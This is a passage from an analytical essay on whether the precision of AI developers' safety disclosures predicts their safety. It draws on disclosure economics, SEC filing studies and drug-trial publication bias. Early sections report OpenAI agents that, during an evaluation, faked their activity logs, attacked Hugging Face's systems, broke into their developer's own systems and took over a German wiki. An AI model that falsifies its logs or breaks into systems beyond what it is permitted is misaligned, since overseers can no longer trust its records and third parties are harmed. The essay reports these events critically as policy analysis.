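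It is less clear whether the fourth category applies. The agents faked parts of their own activity logs, but they did so during an evaluation. OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking ability, so one could argue that the exclusion for evaluations meant to bring out deception doesn't apply. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

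Even reports that meet the threshold won't help the public compare developers, because they are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary, which an analysis for the California Legislature (2025) describes as anonymised. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, also requires the summary to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Ziosi and colleagues say one of California's remaining tasks is to get the government enough information about serious incidents.

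The EU's Code of Practice covers more kinds of harm and sets shorter deadlines for some of them. A developer that has signed its safety chapter must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. California's deadline also starts at discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring can comply with both sets of rules and report very little.

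Some events don't fit the European categories well. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki, which was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It would not cover break-ins confined to the developer's own systems, which OpenAI's agents also carried out, and it might not cover the wiki.

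### Other ways to measure outcomes

Researchers can look for outcome measures that depend less on a developer's willingness to report incidents, but each of these measures can still make some developers look better or worse than they are.

| Measure | May look too dangerous | May look too safe |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that outsiders find | Famous developers whose products carry their names | Developers whose models run unnamed inside other products |
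| Court findings | Rich developers in places where suing is easy | Developers that settle or are beyond the courts' reach |
| Independent tests | Developers that give testers deep access | Developers that train their models for a known test |
| Near misses | Developers that look hard and publish what they find | Developers with poor monitoring |

**Incidents that outsiders find.** Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Reuters linked OpenAI to the German wiki before OpenAI disclosed its role. Suppose outsiders independently find and publish 20% of all incidents at developers A and B from the earlier example. A's record grows from 81 to about 85, and B's grows from 9 to about 27. A now looks about three times as dangerous as B instead of nine times, which is closer to the truth but still wrong. Outsiders are also unlikely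 to notice incidents that stay inside a company.

A court finding is more reliable than a news report because a judge or jury hears evidence from both sides. But findings are rare and come late. California sued OpenAI four months after the July incident, and its claims are still allegations. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and a settlement usually leaves no ruling on who was at fault. A count of findings would omit that case. Counting lawsuits instead would include it, but would also include claims that later fail.

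Independent tests give every model the same tasks, which removes differences in exposure, and the testers rather than the developer record the failures. The results show how a model behaves in a test, but not how much harm it does in use. Investigations inside a company can reveal more, but the company sets the terms. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, studied OpenAI's agents over 18 days, although the company had detected irregular activity earlier, in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A developer that refuses all such access avoids the criticism an investigation might produce.

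**Near misses.** Failures that stop short of harm are more common than disasters, so they give researchers more data. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, and developers could learn similar lessons from near misses before anyone is hurt. But counts of near misses depend more on developers' candour than counts of any other outcome, because there is often no victim to complain. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out the kinds of case the company will disclose. A developer with no such policy might publish no reports, even if its models behaved the same way.

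An auditor could estimate how many incidents a developer had missed by comparing the developer's private list with one compiled by outsiders. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose the developer has found 30 incidents, outsiders have found 20, and six appear on both lists. The developer found six of the outsiders' 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all incidents, the total is 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100, and it missed 70. This estimate will be too low if some incidents are so conspicuous that both groups are likely to find them. The auditor would also need the developer's full list, and California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

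## Why a precise answer might, or might not, signal safer practice

Even a perfect count of incidents would not explain why a developer's wording should be related to them. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s. A seller knows more about a product than buyers do, so buyers have to decide how much to believe and what to conclude when the seller says little. Their models concern job applicants, company managers and fruit sellers, but they show what must be true for a reader to learn anything from a precise answer.

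### When silence gives bad news away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that buyers can see hold no more than 100 apples. The seller may leave the label blank or print something on it, but may print only true statements. If the label reads "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. If the label is blank, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number that fits the label, the seller does best to print the exact number.

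The same reasoning works with many sellers. Suppose developers' AI models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers assume the average score, 50, for any developer that doesn't publish one. Developers with scores above 50 then publish them. The rest average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and this continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman whose reports can be precise or vague but never false. The buyer assumes that anything left out is unfavourable, so the salesman leaves out nothing that matters.

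Taken literally, this argument means that readers should assume the worst about anything an AI developer leaves vague or unsaid. They would take xAI's "appropriate information security standards" to mean the weakest standards that anyone could call appropriate. They would also assume that the four companies that didn't answer the AI Safety Index survey in July 2026 had the worst possible answers. Candour couldn't hurt a developer's reputation, because readers would already have assumed something at least as bad as what it admitted.

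But the argument holds only if readers can check what they are told. Grossman contrasts a claim about the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient can't verify the doctor's claim, mainly because "best" isn't detailed enough. Many of the vague phrases in safety frameworks have the same problem.

Readers also have to know when a seller is holding something back. Milgrom admits that his model takes this to an extreme, as if the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers must also be able to take in everything the seller reports. In another version of his model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A developer with 40 test results could likewise publish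 only its best five, all precise and true. A fixed list of questions, like the Transparency Index's, makes this harder.

### When silence stays ambiguous

Unravelling can stop early if disclosure harms the developer. In *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey that covers his own earlier work, Verrecchia (2001) considers the most convincing harm to be that competitors can use the information. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing a score harms a developer as much as losing 10 points would. Developers below 20 then stay silent, and readers value them at 10, the average for that group. A developer at exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether it publishes or not. If the loss from publishing rises to 20 points, everyone below 40 stays silent.

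Richardson (2001) writes in *Discretionary Disclosure* that Verrecchia also found that a seller with more precise information discloses more, because withholding good information does the seller more harm. This is one reason to expect developers with better tests to publish more of their results.

Silence is also hard to interpret if outsiders don't know what the seller knows. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information that their competitors couldn't exploit, such as earnings forecasts. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a manager has the information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) shows that in that case managers disclose only part of what they know.

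Suppose disclosure is free but only half of developers have tested their models, so the other half have no score to publish. Tested developers with scores above about 41 publish them, and the rest stay silent. The untested models average 50 and the unpublished scores average about 21, so the whole silent group averages about 41. A developer with a score of 10 that stays silent is therefore judged as if it had scored about 41, not 10.

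In practice, developers that skip tests probably have less safe models than average. Readers who know this will think less of developers that publish nothing, which pushes more of those that did test to publish their results. A law can also help, because a large developer that omits the risk summaries California requires can't expect readers to give it the benefit of the doubt.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

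A seller can sometimes persuade buyers of its quality by doing something that a worse seller would find too hard to imitate. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) applied this idea to education. If talented people find studying easier, employers can treat a degree as a sign of talent, even if the course taught nothing useful.

A detailed test report could work in the same way. Suppose customers will pay $2 million more to a developer that publishes one. A careful developer already has the results and spends $500,000 writing them up, while a careless one would need $3 million to build and run the tests, so only the careful developer publishes. If the report cost each of them $1 million, both would publish, and the report wouldn't help customers tell them apart. The signal therefore depends on the difference in cost, which disappears if a careless developer can have an AI model write a convincing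 report for almost nothing and nobody checks it.

Economists call statements that are free to make and impossible to check "cheap talk". As a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare points out, job applicants will all say they are good if an employer asks. But *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk can still be informative when the sender's interests partly match the receiver's. The sender can then credibly reveal a range that contains the truth, though not the exact value.

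Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator can't check the risk but wants restrictions that match it, while the developer wants restrictions 10 points looser. If the regulator believed exact numbers, the developer would understate the risk. But a vague report can be credible if the developer says only "low" for risks below 70 and "high" for the rest. The regulator responds to "low" with restrictions of 35 and to "high" with 85, the middle of each range. At a risk of 70, the developer wants restrictions of 60, which is equally far from both. It prefers 35 when the risk is lower and 85 when it is higher, so it gains nothing by lying.

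If the developer wanted restrictions only 5 points looser, it could credibly use three categories. If it wanted them at least 25 points looser, the regulator could learn nothing from its reports. The vagueness comes from a conflict of interest, which more exact writing would not remove. The developer would need to give the regulator some way to check its reports.

Most AI safety documents fall somewhere between the apple box and cheap talk. Developers can lie, but lying can hurt them, a case that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses. California's ban on false statements is one deterrent, and a developer that publishes a model card with every release also has a reputation to protect. Verrecchia mentions a model in which reputation alone can make managers reveal everything if they deal with the same investors repeatedly. But these deterrents only work if someone is likely to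 discover a false statement.

### Why precision could go with safety

A developer can't truthfully report how many of 40 hacking tasks its model completed unless it ran them. It could make up a number, but it would risk exposure. A precise result is therefore a sign that the developer tests its models, although it may still ignore what it finds. A precise plan is a weaker sign because it is easier to fake.

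**A company has more reason to keep a promise that outsiders can check.** Grossman considers goods whose quality is too expensive to describe or verify. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and that promise costs less for a company that builds good cars. A framework with numbers in it is somewhat like a warranty, because outsiders can tell when the company has broken it. California's maximum penalty for one violation is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the fear of losing customers may matter more. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argue that sellers keep their promises about quality because they would lose future profits if they cheated.

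**Outsiders can act on precise answers.** A customer who reads that a filter misses 3% of attacks can add a second filter, and a researcher may notice that the developer's tests leave out a common kind of attack. This helps only if the answer reaches someone who can use it. Attackers can read public documents too, so publishing some details about safeguards could do more harm than good.

**Writing a precise answer can show a company the gaps in its own procedures.** A manager who has to name the person who can stop a release may find that two executives each thought the other had that authority, or that nobody has it at weekends. The company can then fix the problem before anyone outside sees the document. It might not find such gaps if it hired consultants to write the policy without involving the staff who carry it out.

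In the last three explanations, the answer itself makes the company or its customers safer, so if any of them is right, a regulator could improve safety by requiring precision. A requirement could also help if precision only reveals which developers have done the safety work, because a developer with no test results would have to run the tests, admit that it hadn't run them, or lie.

### Why the link could break or reverse

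**Lawyers can make careful firms vague.** Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from recording incidents, and it can also affect how they word their policies. A plaintiff could use any number in a developer's policy against it, so a careful developer's lawyers may prefer "appropriate measures" to "40 tests before each release", even if the company always runs the 40 tests.

Grossman describes how legal risk can also lead sellers to disclose too much. When the law requires them to disclose every important fact, an unhappy buyer can sue over anything left out. So sellers disclose an enormous amount, some of it irrelevant, and buyers can no longer find the facts that would reveal quality. Legal risk could therefore make AI documents longer as well as vaguer.

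Some careful developers may not bother with public documents. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) presents a model in which some strong candidates skip the effort of signaling their ability because expert employers can judge it directly. Similarly, a developer whose biggest customers run their own safety tests might see little point in publishing a polished framework.

**Weak firms can copy good wording.** Even a developer with the worst practices can quickly copy the testing schedule or list of responsible officers from a rival's published framework. Test results are harder to copy, because they should differ between models and somebody might try to reproduce them.

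**Firms become precise after an accident.** In Jung and Kwon's model, managers who have kept quiet may speak up when investors learn bad news from another source, to show that things aren't as bad as investors fear. A developer has the same motive after a public failure, and also faces detailed questions from customers and regulators. OpenAI published its framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A researcher who compared documents from the end of 2026 with incidents from the whole year could conclude that precise developers are more dangerous, even though some became precise because of the incidents.

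Several of these explanations could be true at once, and theory can't settle which matter most. Verrecchia warns that results in this field are very sensitive to each model's assumptions. For example, competition encourages disclosure in some models and discourages it in others. The table gives a prediction for each explanation and a finding that would count against it. All the comparisons require developers with similar exposure and similar chances of having their incidents discovered.

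| Explanation | What the records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Only developers that did the work can answer | Precise test results go with fewer later incidents, and precise plans much less so | Plans predict incidents as well as results do |
| A checkable promise binds | After publishing a precise promise, a company changes its conduct on that subject more than companies with vague promises do | Conduct changes no more after precise promises than after vague ones |
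| Outsiders can act on what they learn | Public answers lead to more fixes than equally precise confidential ones | Fixes are just as common after confidential answers |
| Writing exposes gaps to the writer | Companies add tests or reassign duties while drafting, before anyone outside reads the document | Drafting leads to no changes inside the company |
| Lawyers make careful firms vague | Documents become vaguer after lawsuits while practice stays the same | Documents stay as precise as before |
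| Weak firms copy good wording | Documents become more alike, and newer ones predict incidents less well than older ones | Newer documents predict incidents equally well |
| Firms become precise after an accident | Precision rises more at companies that have just had an incident than at others | Precision rises equally at companies with no incident |

### How much a precise answer should change a reader's mind

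How much a reader can learn from a precise answer depends on how many weak developers also give one. Suppose there are 200 developers, half with strong safety practice and half with weak. At first, 80% of the strong developers and 40% of the weak ones answer precisely. Then the weak developers learn the wording, and 75% of them answer precisely. (All the figures are invented.)

| Answer | Strong developers | Weak developers | Chance that the developer is strong |
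|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, at first | 80 | 40 | 80 ÷ 120 = 67% |
| Vague, at first | 20 | 60 | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% |
| Precise, after copying | 80 | 75 | 80 ÷ 155 = 52% |
| Vague, after copying | 20 | 25 | 20 ÷ 45 = 44% |

Before reading any answers, a buyer should give each developer a 50% chance of being strong. A precise answer at first raises that chance to 67%, but only to 52% once weak developers copy the precise answers, even though the strong developers haven't changed. A vague answer also becomes less of a warning, because most of the weak developers have stopped giving one.

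Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same results:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of strong developers that answer precisely ÷ share of weak developers that do)

At first the ratio in brackets is 80 ÷ 40, or 2, so even odds become 2 to 1, a 67% chance that the developer is strong. After copying, the ratio is only about 1.07. If it falls below 1, a precise answer becomes a bad sign. Suppose lawyers persuade most strong developers to be vague, so that only 30% of them answer precisely, compared with 40% of weak ones. The ratio is then 0.75, and a precise answer lowers the chance that a developer is strong from 50% to 43%.

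How much a precise answer tells us also depends on how common strong practice is. If one developer in ten has strong practice, and those developers are twice as likely as the others to answer precisely (a likelihood ratio of 2), a precise answer raises the chance that a developer has strong practice from 10% to only 18%.

Asking more questions helps if the answers are independent evidence. Starting from even odds, two independent precise answers, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the chance of safer practice to 80%. But if the same communications team polished both, the second answer adds little, so a long questionnaire may contain less evidence than its length suggests.

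The link between precise answers and incidents will be weaker still, because strong practice reduces the risk of an incident without removing it. Suppose 10% of strong developers and 20% of weak ones have a serious incident in a given year. At first, about 13.3% of developers with precise answers will have one, compared with 17.5% of those with vague answers, a gap of about four percentage points. After copying, the figures are 14.8% and 15.6%, a gap of less than one point, even though strong practice still halves the risk.

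A researcher would need to follow nearly 1,200 developers of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger gap at the usual 5% significance level, but the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies.

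## Evidence from company financial filings

Companies with shares listed in the United States must file a yearly report, called Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Since 2005 the form has included a section on "risk factors", where the company describes what could go wrong. Thousands of companies complete the same form every year, which gives researchers far more evidence than AI developers have produced. Each filing has a public date, so researchers can compare its wording with what happened next.

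### What investors learn from risk factors

In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used software to score the risk sections of 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011 for precision. The software counted names and numbers, which made up about 5% of the words in the average section. Accounting students also rated a sample of the sections, and their 94 ratings agreed only moderately with the software's scores (a correlation of 0.51).

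The researchers then looked at how far each company's share price moved, up or down, in the three days around the filing, after adjusting for movements in the whole market. The average movement was 4%. An increase of one standard deviation in precision was associated with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement, about a fiftieth of the average. Numbers had a larger effect than names, whose effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

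Hope and colleagues tested whether companies that write precisely have more volatile share prices anyway. They found no relation between a company's precision in 2006 and its price movements around filings from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory. This suggests that investors were reacting to the text.

Precise risk sections also seem to have helped professional analysts. Morgan Stanley's analysts publish an optimistic and a pessimistic price for each share, and a wide gap between the two should mean they are unsure. A wider gap went with larger forecasting errors a year later among companies with the most precise risk sections, but the researchers found no clear relationship among those with the vaguest.

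Investors can therefore learn something from a precise risk section, but what they learn may be bad news. The price measure doesn't show whether shares rose or fell, and companies with more volatile shares tended to write more precisely about their risks.

In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013) measured how much companies wrote about risk in 9,076 reports from 2005 to 2008, using a list of more than 300 risk-related words. Companies with more debt and more volatile shares used more of these words, and those with more debt gave a larger part of the risk factor section to financial risks. The use of risk words also slightly predicted future volatility. After the researchers accounted for past volatility, companies at the 75th percentile in the use of these words had 1.9% higher share volatility over roughly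 the next year than companies at the 25th percentile.

The average section was about 4,900 words long, and much of it could have appeared in any company's report. For example, Campbell and colleagues quote the gunmaker Remington Arms, which warned investors in 2009 about "weather and other Acts of God".

### Warnings and safeguards before a breach

In cybersecurity, researchers can compare what a company wrote about hacking with whether it later had a breach. This is a better test than share prices, which are a poor substitute for a record of harm.

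*The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk* (Wang, Rees and Kannan, 2009), a technical report that later became a journal article, covers 62 companies whose breaches made the news between 1997 and 2008 and 62 randomly chosen companies with no reported breach. Their annual reports contained 77 passages on security risks, 43 published before a breach and 34 from companies with no reported breach.

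Software sorted the passages into two types by vocabulary. One type contained words about action, such as "prevent" and "implement". The other mostly named dangers and what they could affect, with words such as "disaster", "loss" and "interruption". The table shows how the two types matched later events in 62 of the passages.

| Type of passage | Breach followed | No breach | Share with a breach |
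|---|---|---|---|
| Words about action | 7 | 20 | 26% |
| Dangers only | 28 | 7 | 80% |

A reader who predicted a breach after every dangers-only passage and no breach after the others would have been right 48 times out of 62 (77%). A reader who predicted a breach every time would have been right 35 times (56%).

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that text about safeguards and text about dangers predict opposite outcomes, but it is fragile. The table covers 62 passages, the same number that the researchers used to train their model, which left only 15 for testing. They also tried different numbers of word groups and kept the number that gave the fewest errors, which makes the model look better than it would on new companies. The comparison companies were chosen at random, so many were probably smaller and less newsworthy than companies whose breaches reach the *Wall Street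 Journal*, and the model may partly have learned how famous companies write.

Action words such as "prevent" can also appear in descriptions of weaknesses rather than safeguards, as in "We may be unable to prevent attacks."

The figures in the table don't apply directly to ordinary companies, because the researchers chose a sample in which half the companies had breaches. Suppose that only 2% of companies report a breach in a year. If each type of passage were as common among breached and unbreached companies as it is in the table, a company with a dangers-only passage would have about a 6% chance of a reported breach, and a company with a passage that included words about action would have about a 0.5% chance. That difference would be large for an insurer with thousands of customers, but about 94% of the companies with dangers-only passages would still have no reported breach that year.

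Wang and colleagues' model grouped companies that wrote nothing about security with those that used words about action, and about 85% of that group had no breach. This conflicts with the economists' argument that readers should assume the worst about a silent seller. A likely explanation is that companies without much worth stealing have little to write about security.

Investors don't seem to have distinguished between the two types of passage until after a breach. The researchers found no sign that investors valued passages about action more than bare warnings when the yearly reports came out. After a breach, however, companies that had published only warnings had share returns about 3.9 percentage points worse than companies that had written about action, although this comparison covers only 26 breaches. Investors' first reactions therefore would not have shown which wording was a good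 sign.

### What happened when every company began to warn

On 13 October 2011 the SEC published guidance on when companies should disclose cyber risks. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, compared filings from before and after the guidance. Before it, companies that mentioned cyber risk were more likely to report an incident later. Afterwards, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The length of the passages on cyber risk was also related to later incidents.

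*Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) reviews earlier research and offers an explanation for the change. Before the 2011 guidance, few companies mentioned cyber risk, and those that did usually faced a real threat. Afterwards, companies of all kinds mentioned it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are at high risk. Before the guidance, 60 of these and 90 of the other 900 mention cyber risk, so 40% of the companies that mention it are at high risk. After the guidance, 95 high-risk companies and 720 others mention it, so the share falls to about 12%, barely more than the 10% among all companies.

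After the guidance, safer companies copied the warnings of riskier ones, which made a mention of cyber risk less useful as a signal. The guidance may not be the only cause, because a mention would also have become less useful if hackers began attacking a wider range of companies after 2011. Signals can also become less useful when weak companies copy the safeguards that strong companies describe.

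Risk factor disclosures in general also seem to have become less useful. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang compared investors' reactions to them before and after the 2008 financial crisis in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, and Haapamäki and Sihvonen report that the reactions weakened.

Changes in the text can still be informative. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* reports that companies that updated their risk factors during the year had lower share returns around the filing date than companies that didn't. Investors apparently notice new warnings even if they skip the old ones.

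Some researchers have tried to measure more than whether a company's filing mentions a risk. In *Cybersecurity Risk*, Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2020) used textual analysis to study companies' exposure to attacks. In *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns*, Celeny and Maréchal (2024) scored companies by how closely their reports resembled a collection of cybersecurity texts. An investor who bought shares in high-scoring companies and bet against low-scoring ones would have earned about 6.9% a year. Celeny and Maréchal interpret this as a reward for holding riskier shares, which would mean that text about danger was again associated with more risk. But high returns don't show that the companies had more breaches. Also, if such a measure is trained on companies that have already been attacked, it may learn to recognise companies recovering from an attack rather than those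 at risk of the next one.

### Describing safeguards under the 2023 rules

The SEC (2023) went further by requiring companies to report significant cyber incidents promptly on a separate form, the 8-K. Their yearly reports must also include a new section, Item 1C, on how they manage cyber risks, how the board oversees this work and what expertise the responsible managers have. Item 1C is the part of a financial filing that most resembles an AI developer's safety framework, because it mainly describes safeguards and responsibilities.

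Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied 3,440 of the first Item 1C sections, all from 2024. The sections averaged 739 words, and about 5% of the words were names or numbers, the same share as in the older risk factors. Summaries written by a language model were on average about 40% as long as the originals.

Larger companies and companies with a risk committee on the board wrote more precisely. Companies also tended to be about as precise as their closest competitors. But companies with a past cyber incident (16% of the sample) were no more or less precise than others, and the same was true of companies with known weaknesses in their computer controls.

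When the rules gave companies more choice about what to disclose, they wrote more about cyber risk after a breach, according to research that Haapamäki and Sihvonen review. This gives some support to the idea that companies become more precise after an accident, but filings from the first year of the compulsory section do not.

AT&T's filings show why a true and fairly detailed description may do little to help predict a breach. In February 2024 the company's Item 1C described oversight by a board committee and "a large team of highly trained security professionals". The risk factors in the same report listed malware, ransomware, stolen passwords, attacks on suppliers and several other kinds of attack. That April, according to AT&T, hackers copied records of customers' calls and texts from its workspace on another company's cloud platform. The risk factors covered this kind of attack, but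 they also covered almost every other kind, so readers had no reason to expect this one in particular. The breach also doesn't prove that the security team was bad.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied what explains the wording of Item 1C and how investors respond to it, so we can't learn from their results whether the precise companies had fewer breaches afterwards. Investors and analysts barely reacted, perhaps because they found the sections uninformative or already knew what mattered.

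The researchers interviewed four industry experts, who thought that companies wrote mainly to satisfy the rule. The experts saw more value inside the companies, where the rule led people to document who was responsible for what. This fits the theory that writing a precise answer exposes gaps in a company's procedures, but four interviews can't show that any company became safer.

Companies can also have good reasons to be vague about cybersecurity. Hackers can read Item 1C, and the SEC lets companies omit technical details that could impede their response to an incident. Haapamäki and Sihvonen therefore warn against treating a less specific section as proof of poor management.

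Most of these studies measure precision or the amount of text, and few come close to measuring candour. Haapamäki and Sihvonen's review includes two earlier findings that bear on it. Companies that wrote about cyber risk in a more negative tone had lower market values. But after a breach, investors punished only the companies whose next yearly report didn't say more about cyber risk. Candour may therefore cost a company more than silence until everyone knows about the problem, and less afterwards.

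### Why the law encourages boilerplate

Shareholders may sue a company that publishes a sales forecast and misses it. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 can protect the company if the forecast came with "meaningful cautionary language", meaning warnings about what could make it wrong. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) point out in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* that the risk factors companies must disclose may count as such language.

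The risk section therefore also serves as a defence in court. If a lawyer leaves out a danger that later occurs, the company may lose its protection. Adding a warning takes one sentence, and companies very rarely remove one, as Campbell and colleagues note, so the lists tend to grow.

According to research that Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite, courts and regulators are less likely to find fault with long, standardised disclosures, even though the word "meaningful" should in principle favour precise warnings over generic ones. Consistent with this, Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that companies whose annual reports contained more legal language, a rough sign that they were worried about lawsuits, wrote shorter and less precise Item 1C sections.

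Companies also have reason to fear that regulators will use their warnings against them. Under the 2023 rules, a company must decide whether an incident is "material", meaning important enough to investors that the company has to report it. Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* observes that the SEC, in its enforcement cases, appears to treat a company's own cyber risk factors as an admission that the subject is material. A lawyer who has read those cases might advise a client to write less about the systems it worries about most.

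Still, companies can get into legal trouble for some kinds of vagueness, such as writing that they "could" suffer a breach when they already have. Linklaters' *Increasing scrutiny of US cybersecurity disclosures* advises companies to update such hypothetical risks after an incident. A similar rule would be useful for AI documents, because a reader can't tell from "our models may behave unexpectedly" whether they already have.

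The SEC also writes to companies whose disclosures it finds inadequate. In one comment letter, it told Eagle Materials, a supplier of building materials, that a warning about its pension investments was "too broad and generic". Shareholders can use such letters in court. When investors sued Credit Suisse for hiding its exposure to risky mortgages, they relied heavily on a letter that criticised the bank's risk section, among other things. The bank settled for $70 million in 2011.

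It is harder to show that the letters made reports more precise. Hope and colleagues found that companies added names and numbers to their risk sections between 2006 and 2011, while the SEC was calling for more detail, but the total word count grew faster. In Haapamäki and Sihvonen's sample, companies that had recently received a comment letter were no more precise than others. But only 4% of the companies had received one, and those letters could have concerned any part of their reports.

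About 45 companies reported a cyber incident on Form 8-K after new rules made such reports compulsory, but only three said the incident had materially affected their business or would do so, according to the Daily Journal. The rules covered only material incidents, so many of the other companies probably reported out of caution. California's AI law has the opposite problem, because its high threshold excludes most incidents.

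### How much of this applies to AI developers

In a sample of 14,865 reports, a correlation of just 0.016 is statistically significant by the usual test, if each report counts as independent evidence. In a sample of 12 AI developers, the correlation would have to be about 0.58. Most of the effects found in financial filings are small, so a study of 12 developers would miss effects of that size even if they existed.

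Financial filings also carry more legal weight than most AI safety documents. Auditors check a company's accounts but not its description of cyber risks, so the description is less reliable than the accounts. But the SEC can review it, and investors can sue over false statements. AI developers have faced comparable penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk only since California's law took effect in January 2026. Before then, they could exaggerate their safeguards at less legal risk, which is a reason to expect a weaker link between wording and safety in older AI documents.

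Developers may also have less to gain from boilerplate. A long list of warnings wouldn't obviously help them use the good-faith exception in California's law. But publicly listed developers, and those with listed parent companies, must also consider securities law, and their lawyers may bring the same habits to both kinds of document.

The 2011 guidance suggests that researchers should treat AI documents from before and after the new laws separately. Once California and the EU told developers which subjects to cover, the presence of a passage on a subject such as loss of control became less informative. What a developer wrote voluntarily is probably better evidence of what it was worried about.

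Outsiders cause most of the breaches in these studies, and they choose their targets partly by what there is to steal. In many AI incidents, by contrast, the developer's own system does the damage, so the developer has more control over whether it happens. Good safeguards might therefore matter more for AI than for cybersecurity, and an honest description of them might be a better predictor of outcomes.

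The evidence on precision is weakest for the companies that most resemble AI developers. Hope and colleagues found that companies that spend more on research and development write less precisely, probably because they don't want to help competitors. When the researchers split their sample, they detected an effect of precision on investors only among companies that reported no research spending.

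## Evidence from drug companies and hospitals

Medicine offers better evidence on candour than finance does, because researchers can sometimes see what an organisation left out, which they usually can't with financial filings. Drug companies send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fuller results than they publish, and English hospitals count deaths separately from the mistakes their staff report.

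### Failed trials that doctors never saw

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register the trials it plans to rely on with the FDA, specify its methods in advance, and submit the results afterwards, including the raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and a search of medical journals for the same trials.

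| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, same verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In a positive trial, the drug beat a placebo on the main measure the company had chosen beforehand. Questionable trials include those in which the drug failed on that measure but succeeded on several others.

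A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The journals also overstated the drugs' average benefit over placebo, which was 0.41 standard deviations in the published articles, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%.

In the FDA's figures for the published trials alone, the average benefit is 0.37. So about 0.06 of the exaggeration came from leaving trials out, and the other 0.04 from how the articles presented the published ones. In 11 articles, a favourable result replaced the disappointing main one, and nine of those articles omitted the main result altogether.

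Articles like these can be very precise, listing exact doses, patient numbers and statistical tests. Software that counts names and numbers would probably score them highly. But they lack candour, and readers can't tell that from the text.

Turner and colleagues could not determine whether the companies had failed to submit articles or the journals had rejected them, so the gap isn't purely a measure of companies' candour. Still, 22 of the 23 unpublished trials were negative or questionable, compared with 14 of the 51 published ones. A doctor who assumed the worst about every missing trial, as the economists' theory recommends, would have been right 96% of the time, but doctors didn't know which trials were missing.

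### What a duty to publish changed

A public register can solve that problem, because it lists trials before anyone knows their results. A US law of 2007 and a later rule require the organisers of many trials to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must also post summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

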